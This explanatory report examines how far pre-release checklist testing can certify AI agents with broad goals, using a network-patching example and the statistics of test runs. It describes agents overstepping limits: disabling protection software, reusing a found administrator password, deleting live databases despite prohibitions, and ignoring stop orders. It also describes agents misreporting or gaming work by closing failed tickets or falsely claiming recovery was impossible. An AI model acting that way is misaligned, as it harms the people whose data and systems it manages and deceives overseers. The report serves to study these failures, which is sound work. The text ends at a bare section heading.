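# Verifying the safety of AI agents with broad goals, and the limits of pre-release checklist testing

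## What a pre-release safety test certifies

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it plan, call tools and act over many steps without a person approving each one. Companies use agents to answer customers, write and deploy code, process invoices and maintain computer systems. Many work from a broad goal, such as "patch the company's network", which states a result and leaves the steps to the agent. A maker can test an agent before release, but afterwards the agent will choose its own steps in places the tester never saw. One problem in verification is how much the test can establish about that later use. Most existing methods for judging this come from product safety, where regulators and engineers rely on a procedure called conformity assessment.

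### The parts of an agent

An agent is built around a model, in most current products a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model alone changes nothing outside the conversation. The harness is the software that connects it to tools, files and accounts and carries out its actions. If the model's output includes a request to run a command or look up an order, the harness executes the request and returns the result as new text, which the model uses to produce its next request. Each such action through outside software is a tool call. Credentials (passwords, keys, access tokens) determine which systems will accept the calls. Memory is whatever the harness stores from earlier steps or sessions and includes in the model's input again.

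A run is one attempt at a task, from the instruction until the agent stops. A run's trajectory is its full sequence of states and actions. An agent given the same instruction may follow a different trajectory on each run, partly because the model's output varies by chance and partly because the systems around it respond differently.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five traits that distinguish agents from other AI systems. An agent breaks a high-level goal into ordered sub-tasks, calls outside tools, carries out intermediate steps without separate approval, changes things outside itself (such as by sending an email or making a payment), and adjusts its plan based on the results. The paper treats tool use as the critical difference from a standalone language model. However, the EU AI Act does not define "agent", and *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*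 (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), an account of a Brookings Institution workshop with more than 40 experts, reports no consensus on the term's meaning. The workshop account recommends describing systems by their degree of autonomy, learning capacity and goal-directedness.

A customer-service chatbot that makes up a refund policy gives a customer wrong text, while an agent can pay the wrong refund or report a refund it never made. Both examples come from *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from Singapore's AI Safety Institute for people who test AI products.

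Scripted automation also acts on outside systems, but a programmer has fixed its steps in advance, so a tester can compare the recorded steps with the intended ones. Singapore AISI recommends this comparison for agents with a pre-defined workflow. It may mislead for more open-ended agents, which can reach the correct result by another path. For these, the institute suggests checking milestones and end states instead, such as whether the agent updated a file correctly, regardless of which tool it used. However, an agent that updated the file correctly after reading a mailbox it should not have opened would pass an end-state check, unless the tester also examined the steps it took.

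### How conformity assessment works

Conformity assessment is how a maker or an outside body shows that a product meets stated requirements. In a slide presentation, NIST, the US standards agency, reduces it to four questions: How should the product perform? How do we know that it does? Who says so? And "What about assurances next week?"

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) uses a water pipe, which has an evident purpose, to illustrate a requirement. A performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and provides a method for testing a sample, but lets the maker choose the material and design. A laboratory runs the test and reports the data, and a reviewer decides whether the data demonstrate conformity. If they do, someone issues a statement saying so, called an attestation. Repeating some of these checks at intervals, called surveillance, keeps the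 attestation valid.

Some specifications leave almost nothing to judgement. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes one that the European Commission wrote for medical tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV. It specifies the number of experiments, whether laypeople or experts administer the test, the metrics to record and the thresholds for acceptance.

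An attestation covers only the requirements it is based on. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot that meets a standard for the electrical safety of its cord but whose heating element may still be dangerous. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary of the field, defines "scope of attestation" as the range of objects or characteristics that a statement covers. It also notes that the assurance does not by itself provide a legal guarantee. A certificate therefore means that a product met certain requirements under a certain method, which is a narrower claim than that the product is safe.

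In the same vocabulary, an attestation by the maker is a declaration, and one by a third party, independent of the maker and with no interest in using the product, is a certification. The European Union provides for both in Decision 768/2008, the template for its product laws. Under the Module A procedure, the maker compiles the technical documentation and declares conformity "on his sole responsibility". Under Module B, a notified body (an outside assessor that a national authority has approved and reported to the Commission) examines the technical design and issues a certificate if the design meets the requirements. In some variants, the body also examines a specimen "representative of the production envisaged".

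The European Commission considers the maker's own assessment an option for products of low risk and complexity. Carnahan and Phelps likewise associate makers' declarations with cases where a failure has minor consequences, or where penalties and ways of removing bad products from the market are adequate. Certification can give more confidence because the certifier has to be impartial. But the certifier works from the same requirements as the maker, so if those leave out the heating element, the certificate won't cover it either.

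### Four assumptions behind a test result

A pressure test is short, but the pipe may then stay in the ground for decades. Applying the test result to all that later use requires four assumptions.

One assumption is that the product on sale is the product the laboratory tested. Under Module B, the maker must inform the notified body of any modification that may affect conformity, and such a modification needs additional approval. Changes after sale can have a similar effect. Cooley's *The new blue EU updates key Blue Guide to products laws* (2022), a law firm's summary, lists the Commission's three conditions for treating a modified product as new: the change alters the original performance, purpose or type in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee; the nature of the hazard changes or the risk increases; and someone makes the product available or, where the law covers it, puts it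 into service. The Commission applies similar conditions to software updates. This assumption is harder to rely on for an agent, because its behaviour depends on the combination of its model, harness, tools, credentials and memory, and several companies, including the customer, can change one of these after the test.

It must also be possible to describe the conditions of use. The European Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on product rules (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022), bases assessment on the product's intended use, as determined by the maker's information or the product's design and construction, and on conditions of use that the maker can reasonably foresee. A use is foreseeable if it could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". The maker of a professional machine tool may therefore assume that trained workers will use it under supervision, and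 is not responsible if a rental firm gives it to untrained consumers. When an agent has a broad goal, many of the conditions arise from its own earlier actions, which a standard based on predictable human behaviour does not obviously cover.

The tests also have to sample those conditions. In factory production, much of the sampling is of units. An inspector, for example, takes some pipes from a batch to check whether the manufacturing process stays within limits. Copies of a piece of software are identical, so testing more copies adds nothing, and the tests have to sample situations and runs instead. Engineers can partly avoid this problem with conventional software. As Pouget and Zuhdi explain, they can divide it into simple components, check each in isolation and then validate the combination. Machine-learning systems cannot be divided in this way, so their makers have to rely on intensive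 testing, but it is difficult to predict behaviour in new situations from the results. For this reason, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3, the functional-safety standard for software, recommends against AI in safety-critical systems.

For test coverage, Singapore AISI advises mapping all categories and variations at the start, then choosing test cases from each. This suits a checklist test, which is a fixed set of scenarios or requirements, each marked pass or fail before release. But it assumes that someone can identify all the categories and variations in advance. An agent with a broad goal works in an open-ended state space, meaning that nobody can list or bound the possible situations beforehand, partly because the agent's actions create new ones.

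A pre-release test also assumes that the tester can recognise a failure. Every step in a long trajectory may look reasonable by itself, and Singapore AISI observes that failures may become apparent only across a sequence of steps. It also recommends checking what an agent did against what the agent claims to have done. Human graders are the most reliable but do not scale easily, so testers often use a second language model as judge. Its judgments can vary from one run to the next, and it can share the biases of the system under test.

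### Capability, propensity and safeguard tests

People use "safety test" to mean three measurements that need different set-ups. A capability test measures what the agent can do at its best. The tester gives the agent clear instructions, good tools and repeated attempts, and switches off any filter that would interfere. A propensity test measures what the agent tends to do under ordinary instructions, including how often it does something nobody asked for. A safeguard test measures whether the limits around the agent still work when someone, or the agent itself, tries to get past them. These limits include input and output filters, restricted credentials, alarms and approval steps.

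Suppose a shop authorises an agent to grant refunds of up to 100 euros, and the agent never pays out more in 200 ordinary disputes. This is evidence about the agent's propensity to overpay. It does not show that the agent would be unable to pay 5,000 euros if a fraudster persuaded it to try, or that the payment system would stop it. If the payment system had blocked three excessive refunds during the test, a tester who looked only at the money paid out would credit the agent with good behaviour when the payment system had prevented the overpayments. The next customer might connect the same agent to a payment system with no cap.

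The questions Singapore AISI gives evaluators to identify relevant risks nearly match this division. They cover the system's capabilities and the failure modes that go with them, the guardrails in place, the risks those guardrails leave open, and the risks that emerge if the guardrails fail. No question covers tendency separately, so it has to fit under "failure modes". The separation matters because a system often has good results of one kind and bad results of another. According to Tabassi and colleagues, agents that perform well on model-level safety benchmarks often fail under red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the system. They list as an open research question whether strong security in one layer, such as the harness, can compensate for weakness in another.

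### How evaluators describe the difficulty

Singapore AISI notes that much evaluation research has focused on models, while users deal with systems built on top of them. A model that ranks high on a public leaderboard may still fail once a company adds its own data, filters, retrieval components or longer workflows. The institute therefore wants testers to reproduce production conditions, including the access that end users have, the same memory and guardrails, and faithful copies of outside tools. It also wants the test environment isolated so that tests don't affect live systems. Isolation makes production conditions harder to reproduce, because a copied mail server behaves like the original only in the respects the tester thought to copy, and an agent that chooses its own steps may depend on something the tester left out.

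The institute knows of no universal standard for setting the pass mark. It proposes that evaluators name the failures that are unacceptable whatever the overall score, and have the maker fix and retest those. For other failures, they can compare the agent with its previous version, with human performance or with similar systems. Such a comparison establishes less than a pressure limit does, because whatever the agent is compared with may also perform poorly.

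Tabassi and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that a single accuracy score cannot capture the variation between an agent's runs. They place the field at a "Wright Brothers" stage of impressive demonstrations under controlled conditions. Most benchmarks cover minutes or hours. Over longer periods, an agent accumulates state (information from earlier steps that shapes later ones) and its errors can compound. Methods for testing this remain largely unexplored. They call for controlled pilots and monitored trials with real users in addition to benchmarks. Their paper records expert discussion and contains no new measurements, so it is better evidence that specialists consider the problem unsolved than of how large the problem is.

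They say that if benchmark performance does not reliably predict behaviour in deployment, establishing the evidence needed to certify agents remains an open challenge. Certification looks more feasible when an agent's purpose is narrow. Singapore AISI tells evaluators to test a medical documentation system on clinician-patient summaries, which are plentiful and can be sampled. There is no comparable stock of cases for an agent told to keep a company's computers secure, because the situations it will meet depend partly on what it decides to do first.

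## How one goal becomes thousands of actions: patching a company network

Suppose a company with 400 servers tells an agent on Friday evening to "patch every critical vulnerability by Monday". A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, and a patch is a software change that removes it. Many patches take effect only after a program or the whole machine restarts. The instruction includes a result and a deadline, but the agent has to decide which servers to start with, when to interrupt them and what to do if a patch fails. If each server takes eight to ten tool calls, the agent will make 3,200 to 4,000 calls in total.

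### From the instruction to the tool calls

The agent first takes inventory by querying the company's list of machines and running a vulnerability scanner, which returns machine names, software versions and known flaws. A server that was off during the scan is missing from the scan results. An empty result could mean that a machine has no flaws or that the scanner failed to log in. The agent can do harm by treating the results as complete, or by extending the scan to addresses that belong to a supplier.

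It then ranks the flaws using published severity scores, lists of flaws that attackers already exploit, and the company's notes on what each server does. There can be many flaws to rank. Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025 (Khaleej Times, *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages*, 2026). Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026. Attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or about 1.4 percent. An agent that is short of time could shorten its list of critical flaws by reclassifying the difficult ones as less than critical instead of fixing them.

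To test a patch, the agent installs it on a test server with a package manager (a program that installs and removes software), then checks whether the services start. The test server seldom has the same traffic, data or connections as the real one, so a successful trial is limited evidence that the patch will work there. Skipping the trial saves hours, and people under pressure also skip it. Yuval Itzchakov, chief technology officer of the company A Security, told Khaleej Times that emergency patches often go into core infrastructure within hours and without full testing.

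To schedule the work, the agent uses traffic graphs, calendars and records of which systems depend on which, then writes its plan into a job scheduler. A payroll server may look idle on Saturday nights because the graph covers three weeks and the monthly payroll job runs in the fourth. Restarting the server during that job could leave the payments half finished.

During the rollout, the agent installs patches on the live servers, usually through a management tool that can send one command to hundreds of machines and report success or failure for each. The risk grows with the size of the batch. Sending a patch to all 400 servers at once is the fastest way to meet the deadline, but a defective patch would reach every server before the agent received the first error.

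When the agent restarts a server, it loses contact until the server responds again. A response shows that the operating system is running, but the database may need another 20 minutes to recover. If the agent assumes from the response that the server is ready, it may restart the next one too early.

To check the result, the agent repeats the scan and sends test requests to the services. Some scanners read the version number of the installed file, but the old version can keep running until someone restarts the service. The scan then lists the server as patched even though an attacker can still break into it, and an agent that relies on the scan will report success.

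If a service fails, the agent can remove the patch or restore a snapshot, which is a saved copy of a machine's disk. Restoring a snapshot from midnight erases any orders that customers have placed since then. Either option reopens the vulnerability, and the agent has to plan again with less time left.

The agent can also go beyond the tools on this list. If it can run code, it can write a script for a task that no existing tool handles, and that script is a new tool that nobody has tested. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft European cybersecurity standard for AI names open-ended code execution as a risk.

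### Safe commands in an unsafe sequence

Three of the 400 servers, A, B and C, hold copies of the customer database. The database accepts a change only when at least two of the three confirm it, which prevents the copies from diverging if the network splits. Restarting A leaves B and C running, so customers notice nothing. But if the agent restarts B while A is still down, only C is left to confirm changes, and the database stops accepting orders.

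A checklist for each restart might cover whether the server is within the authorised scope, whether the patch passed its trial, whether a recent backup exists and whether the time falls within the maintenance window. A and B pass every check. The outage happens because the two restarts overlap, which neither checklist records. Safety is therefore a property of the whole trajectory, and a tester cannot establish it by approving commands individually.

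Requiring the agent to check that the other two servers are running before each restart prevents only the simplest version of the accident. A may respond to the check while it is still copying the changes it missed. Two parallel processes may also check the cluster in the same second, each correctly find all three servers running, and then restart one server each. A reliable rule has to govern the whole cluster, for example by allowing only one process at a time to hold permission for a restart.

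Permitted actions can also combine to expose secrets. A company may allow the agent to read server configurations and to post questions on a software supplier's public forum. The agent could then publish a password by posting a configuration file that contains it.

### Trajectories as a formal object

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action. They write it as π(aₜ | hₜ), where aₜ is the action at step t and hₜ is the history up to that point:

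hₜ = (q, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

Here q is the user's request and each o is an observation, the output a tool returned after an action. In the patching example, q is the Friday instruction, a₁ might be a scan, and o₁ might be the resulting list.

To describe safety, the model must also include the state, which is the actual condition of all 400 servers, their data, the network and any jobs in progress. The state does not appear in the history because the agent never observes all of it, a limitation called partial observation. Two different states can produce the same observation, as with the empty scan result. The agent will then choose its next action with the same probabilities in both states, even if the action is safe in only one.

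A safety property can then be defined as a set of forbidden trajectories, and a run is safe if its trajectory is outside the set. For the cluster, the set contains every trajectory in which fewer than two database servers are ready at some moment, so a monitor with full information could check each state separately. A rule that every patch must spend a day on a test server before it reaches a live one also requires the history, since the state of the live server alone does not show whether the trial took place. In computer science, a violation of a safety property must also occur at a definite point, and no later action can undo it. Restarting B while A is down is a violation of this kind. A test of the end state could miss it, because by Monday morning the database may be running again with all its patches.

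Errors can also carry over from one step to later ones. Lv and colleagues point out that a changed observation enters the agent's history and influences every later decision. If a scan wrongly lists A as an unused machine on Friday, the agent may schedule A and B together on Saturday and see no conflict in its plan.

There are too many possible trajectories for a tester to try them all. Even if the agent patches machines one at a time, it can patch 20 machines in 20! different orders (20 × 19 × 18 × ... × 1), or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Testing them all at a billion orders per second would take about 77 years. For 400 machines, the number of orders has 869 digits.

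These numbers exaggerate the difficulty because most orders are equivalent for safety. Suppose 17 of the 20 machines are independent web servers with spare capacity and the other three are the database cluster. If the agent waits for each machine to recover fully before restarting the next, every order is safe. If restarts can overlap, restarting a database server is safe if the other two are ready and unsafe otherwise. A tester who knows about the cluster can cover this hazard with a few test cases.

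The important number is therefore how many kinds of situation differ in which actions are safe. Ten independent yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a backup is recent or a disk is nearly full, give 1,024 combinations, and 30 give more than a billion. Many of these combinations will again be equivalent, but grouping them requires someone who knows the system well. The grouping also stays incomplete, because the agent may create new states during the run, for example by changing a setting or writing a script.

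### A routine update that passed its checks

People and conventional software can also miss a relevant class of situations. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update to Falcon, its protection software for Windows computers. The update was a small file describing suspicious behaviour. Microsoft estimated that it crashed 8.5 million computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed again at every start, so staff had to repair them by hand.

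CrowdStrike published its root-cause analysis the following month. The template behind the new file defined 21 input fields, but the Falcon software supplied only 20 values. In earlier files of this type, the last field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the software never needed the missing value. The July file had a specific criterion in that field, so the software tried to read past the end of its list of values. An automated validator had approved the file before release because of a bug in its own code. The earlier files had worked since March, but this was evidence only about files with a wildcard in the last field. CrowdStrike also sent the file to customers without a staged rollout, which would have limited the damage, and introduced staging afterwards.

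As AI models sped up the discovery of vulnerabilities, companies rushed to patch them, and several outages followed in the United States in November 2026. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked badly implemented patches to outages at the National Security Agency (NSA) and several banks. *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* (Singh) reports that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, suspected the NSA had applied multiple patches together. If she is right, testing each patch separately might not have revealed the problem.

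It is uncertain whether the outages share a cause. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) found that officials had explicitly tied only the NSA outage to AI-driven patching. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug in its own hardware, Microsoft blamed an earlier network upgrade, and the Federal Aviation Administration pointed to excessive data from routers in Texas and Arkansas. Nothing indicates that autonomous agents installed the patches, either. The outages are relevant to the example because the deadline was similar. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams don't always have time to test every update fully, because attackers can exploit a known flaw during testing. An agent with a Monday deadline faces the same trade-off, and if it never installs an insufficiently tested patch, it may leave the company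 open to attack.

### When a harmful step serves the goal

In the cluster example, the outage doesn't help the agent complete its task. Other harmful steps do, at least as the company measures completion. Suppose the company counts the critical vulnerabilities still open on Monday. On one server, the protection software blocks a patch because the installer changes a system file. An agent with administrator rights can switch the protection off, install the patch and continue. The vulnerability is then gone from the report, and the report doesn't show that the protection is missing.

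Another server rejects the agent's login. Earlier in the run, the agent read a configuration file containing an administrator's password, and that password works on this server. Nobody issued it for this task, so using it takes the agent outside its authorised scope, but the server can't distinguish the agent's login from the administrator's own.

The patch fails three times on an old machine. The agent has permission to close repair tickets, and closing this one removes the machine from the list of unfinished work. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg, chief technology officer of the security company NormCyber, describes a similar pattern in which an agent takes an action nobody intended and sometimes then reports that the task went fine. He recommends checking the outcome against system logs that the agent cannot alter.

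The company could prohibit all three steps in its instruction, but it would first have to think of them, and the agent would still have the rights and passwords needed to take them.

### Damage in ordinary IT and coding work

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reported that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. By Lemkin's account in SFist (2025), the agent also fabricated reports and user data and told him that recovery was impossible. Yet The Stack found that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback that included database changes, and *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a University of Alicante blog post, states that Replit recovered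 the data. The agent's false claim about recovery could have caused further harm if Lemkin had believed it and abandoned the data.

The freeze was an instruction to the agent, which could still delete the database. A written prohibition failed again in April 2026 at the software company PocketOS. According to Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, an agent built on the coding product Cursor and the model Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database while trying to resolve a credential mismatch. The agent had been doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. Its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

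Abdelwahab, writing for the hosting company Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete the storage volume. The token covered the customer's entire account, although Railway also offered narrower ones. A deletion through Railway's website could be reversed for 48 hours, but one made through its programming interface took effect immediately. The interface accepted the agent's request because the token was valid, just as it would have accepted one from a deployment script.

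TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that PocketOS's chief executive, Jeremy Crane, blamed these surrounding systems more than the model. Railway eventually recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface. Its changes support Crane's view that the permissions and the deletion process needed repair. They do not explain why the agent treated deletion as a reasonable way to fix a credential problem. A different agent with the same token might have stopped to ask.

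A similar dispute concerns an interruption at Amazon Web Services in December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary, the Financial Times reported that engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", interrupting a service for 13 hours. Amazon disputes this and blames user error, saying that a role was misconfigured and that any developer tool or manual action could have exposed the problem. It says the event affected one cost-reporting service in one of its 39 regions, and that it has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The two explanations are partly compatible, because an agent chooses among the actions its role allows. A safety test of the agent under a correctly configured role would not have revealed this failure.

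Partial observation was the main cause of a data loss in September 2026. A developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to carry out 11 repair jobs on copies of his files and leave the originals alone. Ten went smoothly. TechRadar's *I broke something* reports that the last job involved a test folder with 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but pointed to the live files. The agent wrote its own clean-up script, which, according to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, protected the linked folders but not the directories beneath them. In 103 seconds the script deleted 55,550 files, 48,218 of which were live. These details come from the developer's post, which is no longer online. If they are accurate, the agent had recognised the hazard but guarded against only one form of it. The ten successful jobs gave no warning because they did not involve the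 same clean-up.

The assistant OpenClaw worked correctly when Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, tried it on a test mailbox. In her real mailbox, in February 2026, it began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages and continued despite her orders to stop, according to 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*.

The security vendor Cyera tried to count such cases in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. According to RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, Cyera examined 7,246 public incident reports from September 2023 to May 2026, of which 344 concerned companies. It found actual damage in 137 cases, including 65 deletions of data. The agent almost always had access to a command line or code repository and did not ask for confirmation of dangerous commands. Cyera estimates that mandatory human approval of irreversible actions would have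 prevented most of the 344 incidents, though it sells products for controlling agents and so has an interest in that conclusion. Public reports also omit incidents that companies keep private and the far larger number of uneventful runs, so the count shows that such damage occurs repeatedly but not at what rate.

### What benchmarks for this work measure

Benchmarks could supply a rate because they record both successes and failures. ITBench, which IBM researchers released in early 2025, tested agents on 94 IT operations scenarios. Agents using the leading models of the time resolved 13.8 percent of the scenarios on keeping services running, 25.2 percent of those on security and compliance, and none of those on managing costs. Models have improved greatly since, so these scores do not show what current agents can do.

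If the benchmark checked only end states, an agent that deleted and recreated the environment would pass, so a higher score would still leave much of the patching problem unsolved. To measure safety, the benchmark would have to define which intermediate events count as failures.

Lv and colleagues examined a related weakness in how agents respond when familiar tools change. They trained a model with seven billion parameters, small by current standards, on 6,050 examples until it performed almost perfectly under unchanged conditions. One version learned by imitating worked examples and another through rewards for correct results. Across 880 test cases, the researchers then renamed tools, kept a familiar name but changed the description to forbid the tool's use, or had a tool return an error or nothing. Both versions performed worse. The version trained by imitation relied too heavily on familiar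 names, while the version trained through rewards had difficulty recognising that a task was impossible. The tasks were simple calculations and location searches, so the results do not predict how a current agent would handle a patching job, but they are a controlled example of near-perfect test performance that depended on the tools staying the same.

Randall Hunt, chief technology officer of the consultancy Caylent, says in TechTarget's *AI agent security* that many teams test an agent on the expected path, but far fewer test it with ambiguous instructions, failing tools or endless retries. An agent patching 400 servers over a weekend could easily encounter all three.

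## How many test runs a safety claim needs

Suppose a tester lets the patching agent work on copies of the company's network and sees no harmful action in any run. The agent's true failure rate could still be above zero, because a short series of runs can miss a rare failure. The tester can use the number of runs to calculate a statistical upper limit on that rate.

### From clean runs to a failure rate

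Let p be the probability that a run contains a failure, by a definition the tester fixed in advance. If p is the same in every run and the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect another, the probability of N runs without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ. The tester can't observe p, but can calculate how high it would have to be for a clean series to become improbable. The usual threshold is 5 percent:

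(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p ≈ 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/N, at least 95 percent of such test series would contain a failure.

If N test runs produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/N at 95 percent confidence. 300 clean runs therefore support the claim that fewer than 1 percent of runs fail, and a claim of "below 1 in 10,000" needs about 30,000. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If one run fails, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence rises to about 4.7/N, and the 1 percent claim then needs about 470 runs.

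The patching agent makes 3,200 to 4,000 tool calls in a run, so 30,000 runs would take roughly 100 million calls. Each run would also occupy a copy of the network for up to a weekend.

### Small risks per step

A risk that looks negligible for a single step can become large over a long run. If each step has a probability p of causing harm, the probability of at least one harmful step in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1 in 100,000 and n = 2,000, this is about 2 percent. Over 100 such runs, it rises to about 86 percent.

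If the average risk per step is 1 in 100,000, at most 2 percent of runs should contain a harmful step, and fewer will if harmful steps cluster in the same runs. However, the average is hard to measure if the risk changes during a run, as it may when an agent's early errors affect its later decisions. Butler and Finelli noted this difficulty in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), which used the same formula for flight software. Testers would have to put the system in a state typical of each stage of a mission and estimate the risk for that stage separately. For the patching agent, some tests would have to start from the Saturday night stage, with half the servers patched and several repairs unfinished.

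Counting steps instead of runs doesn't reduce the number of runs needed. If 300 runs of 2,000 steps are clean, those 600,000 clean steps support a failure rate below 5 in a million per step. Over a 2,000-step run, that limit is again 1 percent.

### What an observed rate supports

When some runs fail, the tester can calculate a range for the failure rate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July 2026, and AISI's *Incident Report* describes out-of-scope actions in 10 of the runs. That is a rate of 8.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 4.5 to 14.4 percent.

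This interval covers only chance variation around a single underlying rate, and the runs probably did not all have the same rate. The institute tested seven models on two simulated networks. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent, with an interval of about 11 to 35 percent), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. The other five models had none in 44 runs, which supports a rate below about 7 percent if those five can be treated as having the same rate. The overall figure therefore depends on how many runs each model received. With twice as many Mythos 5 runs and the same rates, the overall figure would have been about 11.5 percent.

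The runs were not fully independent either, because later agents used accounts and files that an earlier one had left online. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution. A different mixture of models, tasks and prompts could easily produce a rate outside the interval.

### Where the arithmetic fails for agents

The rule of three applies only if the tester draws runs from the conditions in which customers will use the agent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software reliability always refers to a particular environment. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. With language models, even the wording of a request matters. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*,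 had a model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, none of them intended as a trick. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B from about 1 in 8 million to 28 percent. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models, but a tester who always gives the patching instruction in the same words would not find out whether it does. Conditions also differ if the model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness).

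Test runs are plausibly independent when the system starts afresh for each task. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the typical justification that the software's memory and the state of its surroundings effectively reset between tasks. But an agent with memory does not reset, and neither does a live network that it has modified.

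Repeating the same scenarios can add little evidence. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems and found that a few values caused most of the errors. In one problem, 82 percent of a model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Suppose a tester runs 30 patching scenarios ten times each without a failure. If the scenario almost completely determines whether the agent fails, the 300 runs contain only about 30 independent pieces of evidence, and the upper limit on the failure rate is near 10 percent instead of 1 percent.

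The agent must also stay the same throughout the test. After a failure, the maker usually changes something and tests again. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault and that the resulting loss of reliability has no upper limit. If the maker collects 100 clean runs from each of three successive versions, the latest version's runs support only a claim that its failure rate is below 3 percent. The maker can count all 300 runs toward the latest version only if it can show that the changes had no effect on safety.

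Test runs support a weaker safety claim when the tester's checks miss some failures. If the checks catch a fraction d of failures, N runs with no detected failures support a claim that the true failure rate is below about 3/(N × d). If the checks catch half of all failures, for example, that limit is about 2 percent after 300 such runs. In practice d is often unknown, because estimating it requires a set of failures that someone found by other means.

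### The results on ultra-reliable software

Engineers met these limits decades ago, when computers began controlling aircraft. Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight could be at most one in a billion. At that rate, a tester running one copy would wait an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years, and one failure would still give a very uncertain estimate of the failure rate.

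Littlewood and Strigini also examined two ways to avoid such long tests. One is to repair each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. They saw a similar slowdown in data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and repairing it improves reliability less.

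The other way is redundancy, in which several teams write separate versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, and different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. A company that uses a second AI model to check an agent's actions therefore can't multiply the two error rates to work out how often both will fail, since both models may misjudge the same situation.

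Littlewood and Strigini calculated that someone with no prior knowledge of a system who sees it work for t hours without failure should expect a 50 percent chance that it will work for another t hours. A system that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours thus has even odds of reaching 2,000. For even odds of another billion hours, the observer would first have to see a billion hours without failure.

These results concern what testers can demonstrate, and the software itself may still be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of telephone switches in the US Bell system, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. The evidence of that reliability came from many copies in everyday use, so it was not available before the switches went into service.

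The results also don't rule out more modest claims. Littlewood and Strigini thought accurate predictions were possible in many such cases. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. An agent that sorts invoices doesn't need to be as reliable as a flight computer. Its maker can run 3,000 tests to support a claim that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, if the test invoices resemble the real ones.

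Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the one-in-a-billion test would take about 1.3 years. They consider this optimistic, because systems that receive inputs less often usually need more time to process each one. The patching agent receives few jobs, but each involves waiting for servers to restart. A simulator could shorten the wait, but it might leave out the recovery delays that make restarts dangerous.

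### Testing where failures are likely

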